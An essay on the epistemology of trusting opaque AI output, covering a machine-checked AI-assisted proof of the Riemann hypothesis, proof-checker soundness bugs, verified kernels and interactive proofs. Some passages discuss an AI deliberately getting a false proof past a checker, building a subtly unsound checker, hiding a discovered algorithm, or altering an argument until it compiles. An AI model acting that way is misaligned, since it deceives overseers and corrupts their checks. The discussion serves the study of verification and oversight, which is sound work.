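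Some philosophers think all this checking can justify belief in an opaque system's output. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek call their view *computational reliabilism*. They were writing about computer simulations whose runs no scientist can follow, such as those of the climate or of stress in bones. They held that you are justified in believing a simulation's result without seeing how it was produced, as long as the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time.

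Durán and Formanek name four grounds for thinking a simulation reliable:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification asks whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation asks whether its results agree with measurements.
- *Robustness analysis.* Scientists see whether a result survives when they change the model's assumptions.
- *A history of successful and unsuccessful use.*
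- *Expert knowledge.* This includes the judgment of the people who build the simulation and interpret its results.

Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning in *Beyond Transparency*. On this account, an algorithm is reliable if people have specified, coded, used and maintained it with the help of *reliability indicators*, which include formal methods, performance measures, expert competence and the habits of a research community.

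Of the indicators, only the history of use, most validation, and performance scores are simply records of past success. The others can provide evidence about a case unlike any the system has handled. If two models trained on different data find different proofs of a lemma, that is evidence for the lemma, whatever their records on easier ones. An expert may recognise that an argument uses a familiar method in a sensible place, much as Hardy recognised something in Ramanujan's formulas. But we trust agreement between models, or an expert's judgment, largely because of how well they have worked before, so these indicators also depend partly on a track record. Formal verification depends on one least, because people can study the proof checker's kernel.

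Computational reliabilism is compatible with the claim that opaque systems can give only inductive warrant, because Durán defends justification in general and need not claim that it is a priori. But a defender of the view must specify which process has to be reliable, which epistemologists call the *generality problem*. The process that produced a paper in the October release could be described as OpenAI's model writing, as that model answering a single prompt, or as that model writing about algebraic geometry without a formal proof. These processes may have very different error rates, and a reader needs to know which rate to use.

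It also matters whether the reader knows about the indicators. If a reliable process alone is enough for justification, a reader who has never heard of Lean and believes all 722 papers is justified in most of her beliefs by luck, and Vogel's objection applies to her. If she must know the indicators, she has to find out which ones each paper has, and the papers without formal proofs may have few. Later in October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described such material cautiously, calling its new manuscripts "a form of raw research data".

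## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

If a trustworthy proof checker has accepted a proof, you can believe the theorem without knowing how often its author makes mistakes. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper to explain it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

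### What the hypothesis states

Near a large number x, roughly one whole number in every ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. You can estimate how many primes there are up to a million by adding up 1/ln x for every whole number x from 2 to a million. The sum is about 78,627, which is 129 more than the true count of 78,498. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) gives the version of the hypothesis he considers easiest to understand, which is that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. That is about how far the count would stray by chance if each x had an independent 1/ln x probability of being prime.

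The proof about zeros beyond 7/8 in OpenAI's October release allows much larger errors in estimates of the number of primes than the Riemann hypothesis does. There are about 38 billion primes up to a trillion, and the proof allows an error of roughly 32 billion. The Riemann hypothesis limits the error to about 1.1 million, and the actual error is 38,263.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose value at a complex number s is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros, which the Clay Mathematics Institute calls "non-obvious", have real part 1/2.

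### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Buzzard posted four questions on Xena that people should ask before accepting AI-generated Lean code as proof of a theorem. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a mistake in Lean's kernel? The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through all four.

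To show why the first question needs a human reader, Buzzard wrote two lines of code that define FermatsLastTheorem as the claim that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts the definition, but its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. No program will detect that this isn't what Fermat meant. Anyone could refute this version in a line or two, and a careless reader might then announce that Fermat's Last Theorem was false.

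A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, which is also short, is that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. (Since n can be 0, the list of obvious zeros correctly starts at −2.) If someone had typed the symbol for real numbers instead of the one for complex numbers, the statement would still be true, but only because the function's only real zeros are −2, −4 and so on, which has been easy to prove for over a century. Lean would accept a proof of that statement, even though the proof would be almost worthless.

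According to the communities' statement, experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the definition, which was already part of Mathlib. A reader can also check the definition indirectly, because Mathlib contains proofs that its zeta function equals the series above when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties. The first question is much harder for some other theorems. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

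Compiling the code mainly takes a big computer. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, Buzzard's machine ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores. On the day the Riemann hypothesis proof was released, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors. By the next day, dozens of other people had compiled them and got the same output file.

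The third question matters because a file could define "RiemannHypothesis" as the claim that 1 + 1 = 2, or add the hypothesis as an axiom and then prove it from itself. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis without proving it. According to Lean's documentation, a tool called Comparator takes such a file, a proposed solution and a list of permitted axioms, and tests whether the solution proves the same statement using only those axioms. The statements matched when checked with Comparator and a second tool. Sutherland found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

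To settle the fourth question, people exported the finished proof as a plain data file of about 62 gigabytes, so that no malicious code in the original could interfere, and ran several checkers on it. One of them, nanoda, accepted the proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Lean's official kernel also accepted each of the 175,187 files separately. The communities list the kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier 2026) reports that its run on the full export was still going the following morning. This hardly matters, since the kernel had already accepted every file.

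The communities certified only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's code has four more theorems, which extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions. One of these functions, 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, governs the race between the two kinds of odd prime that Ramanujan misjudged. Sutherland's page shows that the extra theorems passed the same mechanical checks. But the communities don't mention that any expert vetted how these theorems are stated, so a cautious reader still has to answer Buzzard's first question. As Maier points out, mathematicians often use "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for a claim about much broader families of functions, which the code doesn't cover.

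### Mistakes in the checkers

Buzzard had good reason to ask about mistakes in the kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for producing one whole number from another. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid because it exploited a programming mistake that made it possible to prove false statements. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) stresses that the mistake was in the program, not in Lean's logic. The developers had a correction ready within an hour of the report, and in August they fixed other mistakes they found by searching for more.

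The disproof had also passed nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently of Lean's kernel. Kumar had used a week-old version of nanoda that had its own, unrelated bug. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson took this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compared them to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that won't start when you need it. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed.

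Two days later de Moura reported several more mistakes in the kernel, which a researcher at OpenAI had found using an AI system. The second checker, nanoda, had caught all of them. Second checkers are therefore useful, but counting them can mislead. A third checker, lean4lean, shared a mistake with the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. If two checkers each miss a given kind of bad proof one time in 100, both will miss it one time in 10,000 if their mistakes are independent, but still one time in 100 if one is a copy of the other.

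Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such mistakes to prove something false. But he sees no sign that this happened here, and he is betting that the proof will stand. His evidence is that people have had to retract several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but none that had one. This argument relies on the track record of Lean's certificates, not Claude's. It is also weaker than it looks, because a false proof that exploited an undiscovered mistake would have gone undetected too.

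### Two checkers that come with proofs

A better way to guard against mistakes in a checker is to prove that it has none. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, began trying to build such a checker with Claude on 30 July. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that his first design had to justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system based on sets. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical.

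His next checker, con-leche, comes with a single proof that covers every run. In Lean, a statement is a type, which is a kind of collection, and a proof of the statement is a member of that collection. Con-leche's proof uses an interpretation that turns each type into a set and each Lean proof into a member of that set. A false statement such as 0 = 1 becomes the empty set. Con-leche's proof shows that whenever the checker accepts some Lean code, this interpretation works for all of it. If con-leche accepted a proof of 0 = 1, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible. This also answers worries about Lean's logic, because it shows that the logic is sound if set theory is.

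*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent under heavy supervision by Breitner. Con-leche is also fast, checking the Riemann proof in just over three minutes on 64 threads.

A proof about con-leche's code doesn't cover the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions, or the runtime, which manages memory and arithmetic while the program runs. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a program that someone had proved correct in Lean and found a memory error in Lean's runtime. To guard against such problems, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure. Con-ron relies on a different compiler and runtime. The versions of con-leche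 and con-ron that came with Lean at the time could not process one type of definition in the Riemann proof, so they gave no verdict. Newer versions of both accepted the proof.

### Whether the trust is circular

Claude helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and wrote both con-leche and the proof that con-leche is sound. Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run his checks. If Claude were the only source of evidence, we would be in the same position as Roxanne when she tests her petrol gauge by reading it.

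Nobody has to take Claude's word that con-leche is sound, because Lean's official kernel has accepted the proof of its soundness, and people wrote that kernel before Claude could do this kind of work. If Claude had made a checker that accepts false proofs, by accident or on purpose, it could have "proved" the checker sound only by getting an invalid proof past the official kernel.

The official kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof, but mistakes in that same kernel were what made people want con-leche. If the kernel still has a mistake, the soundness proof might be invalid. Even then, for con-leche to accept a bad proof of the Riemann hypothesis, con-leche would need a flaw, the kernel would have to accept the soundness proof despite it, and the Riemann proof would have to exploit it. Honest mistakes are very unlikely to line up like this. A deceiver who wrote both con-leche and the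 Riemann proof might arrange it, but the Riemann proof would still have to get past nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel, all of which checked it directly.

The independent checkers and the official kernel avoid the circularity, because they could have rejected Claude's work and their reliability doesn't depend on Claude's. Running con-leche on its own soundness proof would add much less, since an unsound checker might well accept that proof too.

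People still have to judge what the soundness theorem means. Buzzard's first question applies to it as well as to the Riemann hypothesis, since a theorem could appear to guarantee soundness but actually guarantee something weaker. Anyone who relies on con-leche's proof therefore needs somebody to have read the theorem's statement carefully, even if no one reads the rest.

### What you still have to trust

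Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because of these checks still relies on several things:

- *Definitions.* Mathlib's statement has to mean what Riemann meant.
- *Checkers.* At least one of the programs that accepted the proof has to be sound.
- *Compilers and runtimes.* These have to run that program correctly.
- *Hardware.* A processor can make a mistake, but dozens of computers produced the same output file, and random errors would not have been the same on each.
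- *Set theory.* Its axioms have to be consistent, which means that they don't lead to a contradiction.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the axioms of set theory only need to be consistent, not true, because the hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that you could refute by arithmetic if it were false. In 1984 Guy Robin showed that the hypothesis holds if and only if, for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n). The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the limit is just under 39,880. Maier reports that people have combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to prove Robin's inequality in Lean.

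If the Riemann hypothesis were false, some number above 5,040 would break Robin's limit, and a long enough calculation would prove that it does. But the machine-checked proof derives from the axioms that no such number exists, so the axioms would be inconsistent. The hypothesis is therefore true as long as the axioms are consistent. More checking can't remove this assumption, because no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, but mathematicians already rely on it for most of what they believe.

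### Duede and Davey's second main claim

Duede and Davey first claim that an opaque system's answer can give you no more than inductive warrant. They then claim that such a system can still help you gain a priori knowledge if it stores a proof. They imagine a machine that writes a formal proof far too long for a person to check. You write a program that checks whether the proof starts from genuine axioms and whether each step follows by a standard rule. The program is transparent because you could in principle say what it was doing at any moment, such as checking whether inference 15,435 correctly derives B from A and "if A, then B". If it finds no errors, you know a priori that there is a correct proof, and therefore that the theorem is true. You don't need to know anything about how the machine found the proof.

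The Riemann proof is very close to this example. Claude is opaque, nobody could read 17 million lines, and people do understand how Lean's kernel works. Besides comparing steps with a list of rules, the kernel has to do calculations, some of them long. Five of the files exceeded lean4lean's usual step limit, and Sutherland had to raise it. But a person could do the same calculations with enough time, so they don't make the kernel opaque.

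The kernel's mistakes are a bigger problem for the claim. Its developers could have explained what it was doing at any stage, yet it still handled certain inputs incorrectly, so transparency doesn't guarantee soundness. Duede and Davey can reply that the entitlement was always defeasible, so people who had no reason to suspect the kernel were entitled to rely on it. That seems right, but by November everyone who followed Lean closely did have a reason to suspect it.

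Empirical evidence helped remove the suspicion. People knew that the checkers were up to date, that different programmers had written them, and that they all produced the same result. If knowledge that depends on this sort of evidence counts as empirical, as it did for Appel and Haken's tests, then most experts knew the Riemann hypothesis partly empirically. Con-leche's soundness proof answers some of the same doubts a priori, but only for people who can follow it. Everyone else relies on what experts tell them.

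So I think the second main claim is right about where most of the support comes from, even if few people's warrant is purely a priori.

Accepting the proof didn't require believing that Claude was good at number theory or honest, so the case is not an example of deferring to a better reasoner. A proof that passed the same checks would deserve the same confidence if a known liar had written it, and the programs that checked this one are far simpler than Claude. The method works only when the source can produce a proof for such programs to check. If a model outputs the claim that it has proved a theorem but can't store the proof, Duede and Davey see at best inductive grounds for believing the claim.

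### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Torres reports that Sutherland called the result "an historic moment", and Maier reports that Sutherland put the chance of anything "fishy" at "approximately zero". Yet nobody could explain the proof from start to finish, and Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered large parts of it. He wrote that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages.

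*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check, and it provides certainty. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, explain to each other and use elsewhere. A logical proof used to come with an intelligible one, because no mathematician could write an enormously complicated logical proof without understanding some of the main ideas. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) similarly argues that mathematicians have treated new proofs as a sign of new understanding, and that this sign becomes unreliable when machines can produce proofs without new understanding.

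Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, ranked three AI-assisted results from 20 November by how well people had "digested" them (Tao 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). He put a readable proof about the equations for fluids without friction first. A proof about fluids with friction came second; its strategy is clear, but it still needs a proper write-up. The Riemann proof came last. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct its ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

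The same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Although nobody could read the machine-checked proof, it gave better grounds for believing the hypothesis than Masullo's readable one.

Understanding a proof still has advantages over having a certificate for it. Alpöge expects his method to work for some of the broader families of functions too. Someone who understood the proof could judge whether he is right, while someone who knows only that Lean accepted it has only Alpöge's opinion to go on. And if somebody found a mistake in every checker, a mathematician who had followed the proof would still have her reasons for believing the theorem.

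Formal code can help people reach that understanding. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how Johan Commelin's team formalized a proof by Peter Scholze, who had some lingering doubts about it, and how the team simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Riemann hypothesis* reports that experts have already unpacked OpenAI's October proof about the zeta function. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about Alpöge's proof.

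When somebody publishes a readable version of the proof, Lean's certificate won't automatically apply to it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until it compiles, and that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to its written one. A prose explanation of a Lean proof could also depart from the code. Readers would already know that the theorem was true, but they would have to check the explanation themselves.

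## Questioning a prover stronger than oneself

Lean's checkers could accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis only because Claude had written out every step. Other true claims may have no written proof short enough for any computer to store. A reasoner that knows such a claim is true can sometimes still convince you by answering your questions, even if you think it is a liar.

### Completeness and soundness

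Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, described a conversation between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier who has only a modest amount and can toss coins. At the end, the verifier accepts or rejects a claim. The conversation is an *interactive proof* if the verifier's procedure has two properties:

- *Completeness.* If the claim is true, some prover can get the verifier to accept it with a probability at or very near 1.
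- *Soundness.* If the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it, except with a small probability, the *soundness error*.

"No prover" covers every possible strategy, including that of a prover who knows the verifier's program and has told the truth a million times to be believed now. Soundness therefore holds whatever the prover's record, motives or strength. Goldwasser and colleagues write that the verifier need only trust "the randomness of its own coin tosses".

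The prover's strength matters for completeness, because a weak prover may fail to convince you of something true. A rejection therefore doesn't show that the claim is false. A stronger prover can convince you of more truths, but its chance of convincing you of a falsehood stays below the same limit. With testimony, by contrast, a cleverer speaker may also be better at deceiving you.

### Showing that two graphs differ

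A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if you can turn one into the other by relabelling its points. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, a prover can list which point matches which. Proving that they aren't is harder, because two graphs with 100 points each have about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible matchings, and the prover has to show that every one fails. When Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson presented an interactive proof that two graphs are not isomorphic in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, nobody knew how to write a short proof that would work for every such pair.

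Each round of their protocol goes like this:

1. You toss a coin where the prover can't see it, and pick the first graph for heads or the second for tails.
2. You relabel the points of that graph in a random order and send the prover the result.
3. The prover tells you which graph you started with. If it is wrong, you reject the claim.

Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, with two lines meeting at each point. However you relabel the points, the prover can see whether the lines form one loop or two, so it always answers correctly. You could do this yourself for graphs this small, but perhaps not for graphs with six thousand points.

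If the prover is lying, the graphs are isomorphic, and any relabelled graph you send is equally likely to have come from either one. It therefore contains no information about your coin flip. Even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess, so it passes all k rounds with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ, or 1 in 1,048,576 for 20 rounds.

If the prover could see the coin, it would pass every round. László Babai independently invented a kind of interactive proof in which the prover, Merlin, sees all the coin tosses of the verifier, Arthur. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that Arthur can still use a different protocol to verify any claim he could verify with secret coins.

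### Checking a sum without adding it up

The *sum-check protocol* uses public coins. Suppose a prover tells you what you get if you add up the values of

g(x, y, z) = x²y + y²z + z²x

for all eight ways of setting x, y and z to 0 or 1. You both do arithmetic modulo 101, using only the numbers 0 to 100, so that 113 counts as 12. (Since 101 is prime, you can also divide by anything except 0, which makes this a *field*.) The prover says that the total is 6, which is true. The conversation might go as follows.

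1. The prover sends 2x² + 2x + 1, which it says is the sum of g over the four settings of y and z, with x left open. You check that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 5, add up to 6. Then you pick a random number from 0 to 100, say 7. The polynomial's value there is 113, or 12.
2. The prover sends y² + 98y + 7, which should be the sum over z when x is 7. Its values at 0 and 1 are 7 and 106, which add up to 113, or 12, as they should. You pick 40 at random, where its value is 73.
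3. The prover sends 7z² + 85z + 41, which should be g with x = 7 and y = 40. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 174, or 73. You pick 25, where its value is 77.
4. You work out g(7, 40, 25) for yourself. It is 46,335, or 77, so you accept.

Suppose the prover had said 7 instead of 6. The true first polynomial would fail your check, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 40x² + 14x + 27. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 108, which is 7 modulo 101, so it passes. But two different polynomials of degree 2 agree in at most two places, and these two agree only at x = 2 and x = 3. If you pick 2 or 3, the false polynomial gives the correct value, and the prover can be honest from then on. If you pick 7, the false polynomial has the value 65 where the true one has 12, and the prover must now defend another falsehood.

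In each of the three rounds, the prover has at most 2 chances in 101 of escaping like this. If it never does, you will catch it with your own calculation in the last step. The soundness error is therefore at most 6/101, or about 6 per cent. With a larger prime, such as 2¹²⁷ − 1, this bound is about 4 in 10³⁸.

You could have added up eight numbers yourself, but with 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, and the protocol still takes only 100 rounds and one calculation of g at the end. Many logical questions can be written as sums of this kind. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x, so adding up a formula's values over all settings counts the ways of making it true.

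### What unlimited computing power can prove

Adi Shamir extended this method to prove the theorem IP = PSPACE, which *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, dates to 1992. IP is the class of questions that have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer could settle, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. One such question is who can force a win from a given position in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. A full winning strategy might be far too long to write down, but a prover who knew it could convince you that it exists.

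The theorem doesn't guarantee that the prover can do its share of the work in reasonable time. In a sum-check with 100 variables, a prover that knows no shortcut must add about 10³⁰ numbers, which would take 40,000 years at a billion billion additions a second. An imaginary all-powerful prover could do this easily, but a real AI system would struggle. Researchers have therefore developed *doubly efficient* proofs, in which the prover's work is also manageable, for many ordinary computations. Some practical tools now use interactive proofs. For example, *iSMC* (2026) describes a program that tests whether a design meets its specification and certifies its answers interactively.

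### Questioning a quantum computer

A large quantum computer could answer some questions that we don't know how to answer in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. You couldn't check those answers by repeating the calculation on an ordinary computer. In 2004, Daniel Gottesman asked whether you could check them by questioning the machine. Mahadev (2018), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations*, showed that you can, if a certain problem is hard enough.

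You first turn your question into one about the energy of a physical system. If the answer is yes, the system has a low-energy state; otherwise, every state has a higher energy. Someone with the right equipment could estimate a state's energy by measuring each part of it in one of two ways. You don't have the equipment, so you have to ask the prover for the measurements, and it could make them up.

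To prevent this, you send the prover functions to which you hold secret keys. Some have two inputs for every output and others have one, but the prover can't tell which are which. It combines its quantum state with the functions and sends you the outputs, which commits it to the state. You then decide at random whether to test the commitment or ask for measurements. Your keys let you decode the measurements, and without the keys the prover can't alter them to its advantage. The exchange takes four messages, according to *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026).

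The protocol is sound only if quantum computers can't efficiently solve *learning with errors*, the problem of recovering secret numbers from many slightly wrong equations. A prover with unlimited computing power could solve it and cheat. Computer scientists call a protocol with this weaker kind of soundness an *argument* instead of a proof.

If the prover is much more capable than you, this is a big concession. In early December 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by Claude, that solves certain variants of learning with errors much faster than expected. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI und Kryptografie*, reports that the algorithm exploits their extra algebraic structure, and that a group of 21 cryptography experts agreed that it doesn't break current encryption standards. Mahadev's protocol uses plain learning with errors, which lacks that structure, so the algorithm doesn't seem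 to threaten it. But anyone who relies on the protocol is betting that the prover hasn't found a better algorithm and kept quiet about it.

### Models that prove their own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a tiny language model, with 6.3 million weights, to act as the prover. It had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 1,007 and 589 the answer is 19, and the proof is the pair −7 and 12. The verifier checks that 19 divides both numbers and that 12 × 589 − 7 × 1,007 = 19. Any number that divides both 1,007 and 589 must therefore divide 19, so they have no larger common divisor. The proof takes a single message, and its soundness error is zero.

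Amit and colleagues trained a model only to answer, and it was right 99.8 per cent of the time. When they also trained it on finished proofs, it proved 60.3 per cent of its answers. Adding the intermediate steps of the calculation to the training examples raised this to 96 per cent, with 98.6 per cent of answers correct. The verifier therefore rejected 4 per cent of the answers, most of which were right. Even so, the model that proves its answers is better when mistakes are serious, because nothing shows which 2 in 1,000 of the answer-only model's answers are wrong.

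Amit and colleagues also tried rewarding the model whenever the verifier accepted its proof, and methods like this have since become a standard part of training large language models. But a model trained with a verifier may not have one when it answers you, and then you can judge its answers only by its error rate.

Other researchers have trained the verifier too. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) aims for a verifier that accepts no false reasoning on most problems of the kind it was trained on. Because this covers only most problems, the sampling problem with OpenAI's October papers applies here as well.

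### The coins and the warrant

Unlike a track record such as your friend's forty successes with primes, the twenty correct answers about graphs depend on whether the claim in question is true. If the graphs were isomorphic, the prover would have had less than one chance in a million of getting all twenty right. The answers are therefore evidence for this particular claim, and they are equally strong whether the prover is a stranger or one you have questioned for years.

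(One in a million isn't the probability that the claim is false, which also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. If you gave it only 1 chance in 1,000, twenty rounds raise that to 99.9 per cent. And a prover that made a million false claims would get about one of them past you. You can deal with both problems by asking more questions, since 60 rounds bring the error below one in a billion billion.)

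The soundness theorem is a priori. Most people can follow the argument about graphs, and *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a machine-checked proof for sum-check. But the theorem's guarantee applies only if your coins are random and the prover can't see or predict them, and whether that was so is a question about the physical world. If your coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and the prover knows it, it can guess heads every time and survive twenty rounds about once in 27,000 attempts. If it can see the coin through a camera above your desk, it will always survive. Generating "random" numbers from a short seed wouldn't stop an all-powerful prover either, since it could try every seed until it found the one that fits the graphs you had sent.

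You can rely on your memory in a long proof without evidence that it is reliable, but your coins in the graph protocol seem different. The reliability of your memory isn't a premise of the proof, whereas in the protocol you reason that a lying prover would probably have been caught, which is partly a claim about your coins. So the warrant is partly empirical, but the empirical part concerns your own equipment, not the prover.

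This doesn't fit well with Duede and Davey's claim that an opaque system can give you only inductive support unless it stores a proof you can check. The prover gives you answers that it almost certainly couldn't have given if the graphs were the same, but it never gives you a proof that they differ. The support from those answers is inductive in a sense, but it doesn't depend on how reliable the system usually is.

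### Whether a probabilistic proof is a proof

Philosophers had a similar argument about a test for prime numbers that Michael Rabin developed from work by Gary Miller. To test whether n is prime, you pick numbers below n at random and do a quick calculation with each. If n is composite, at least three-quarters of the numbers below it are *witnesses*, numbers for which the calculation shows that n is composite. The chance that ten random picks would all miss the witnesses of a composite n is therefore at most 1 in 1,048,576, the same as for twenty rounds with the graphs.

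Mathematicians accept trial division as a proof that n is prime, but not Rabin's test. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, looked for a good epistemic reason for this and couldn't find one. The reason can't be to avoid mistakes, because trial division of a large number takes so many steps that a slip is more likely than bad luck with Rabin's test. Nor can it be to understand why n is prime, because trial division doesn't explain that either. Perhaps mathematicians value deduction for its own sake, but Fallis finds that explanation unsatisfying.

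In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) suggested that mathematicians want proofs to be *transferable*, meaning that an expert can become convinced by considering the published steps, without trusting the author. Rabin's test doesn't have this property. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, but 18 of the 90 positive integers below it are not witnesses to its being composite. An author could publish a list of only these numbers, beginning 9, 10, 12, 16, and every calculation would be correct. To be convinced by the list that 91 is prime, you would have to trust that the author had chosen the numbers at random, which the list itself can't show.

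Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replied that the author doesn't need to pass on the list and can just write that n is prime and that readers can run the test themselves, much as they fill the gaps in an ordinary proof in their own ways. Easwaran had anticipated this reply, and thought that such readers would be reproducing a result, as scientists do with an experiment, rather than following the author's proof. Fallis returned to the subject in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* and argued that transferability doesn't explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely.

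Jackson's reply is persuasive for primes, because anyone with a computer can repeat the test. It works less well for the graph protocol. You could have written the whole record of the conversation without a prover, by tossing coins, relabelling graphs and filling in the right answers. Goldwasser and colleagues make this observation about a similar protocol of their own. The record therefore convinces nobody else. Your colleagues have to question the prover themselves or take your word for it, and if a company owns the prover and shuts it down, they can no longer question it.

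Cryptographers can avoid this for many claims by replacing the conversation with a short certificate that anyone can check. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate* that such certificates are already widely used, but they are secure only against provers with limited computing power. So a community of mathematicians has good reason to prefer ordinary proofs. Easwaran agrees that this gives an individual who has questioned the prover no reason to doubt the result.

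### Questions without a protocol

All these protocols need a claim with a precise mathematical meaning, but many tasks people give AI systems also depend on human judgment or on facts from the web. Computer scientists treat these as an *oracle*, a source that answers questions but has hidden workings. Chen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE doesn't carry over to computations that consult an oracle, and that other researchers have proved no general method can cover all such computations. If the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all.

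Chen and colleagues do have a method for results that wouldn't change if a small fraction of the answers were wrong. It might suit a verdict that rests on hundreds of independent opinions, but not a contract that one bad clause could ruin. Others have proposed letting two AI models argue for opposite conclusions in front of a weaker judge. This avoids the problem with oracles, but it assumes that the models are equally able and that one is truthful.

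In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider a person who questions a language model directly. One of their examples is a conference organiser who checks a timetable for conflicts by testing its requirements at random. Suppose one of 200 requirements fails. If the organiser picks at random from the full list each time, they need 598 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding the failure, so checking all 200 in turn would be quicker.

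Sum-check does better because one false total forces the prover to send a polynomial that is wrong almost everywhere, so a single random question will probably expose the error. Ordinary arguments don't have this property. A 300-page report on the safety of a bridge may be correct except for one assumption about the soil, and questions about the other pages won't reveal it.

People also make mistakes when checking. If the organiser wrongly rejects 1 correct answer in 100, an honest model has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 questions. Zhang and colleagues can still limit the risk of accepting a false claim, but only if they are given limits on how often a check passes when the claim is false and how often the person gets a check wrong. They also leave out statements that aren't definitely true or false.

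Most technical judgment falls outside these conditions. Engineers decide whether a model of the soil is good enough, and doctors decide whether the results of a trial apply to older patients. No theorem limits how often a clever and dishonest expert would satisfy you on such questions, however long you questioned them.

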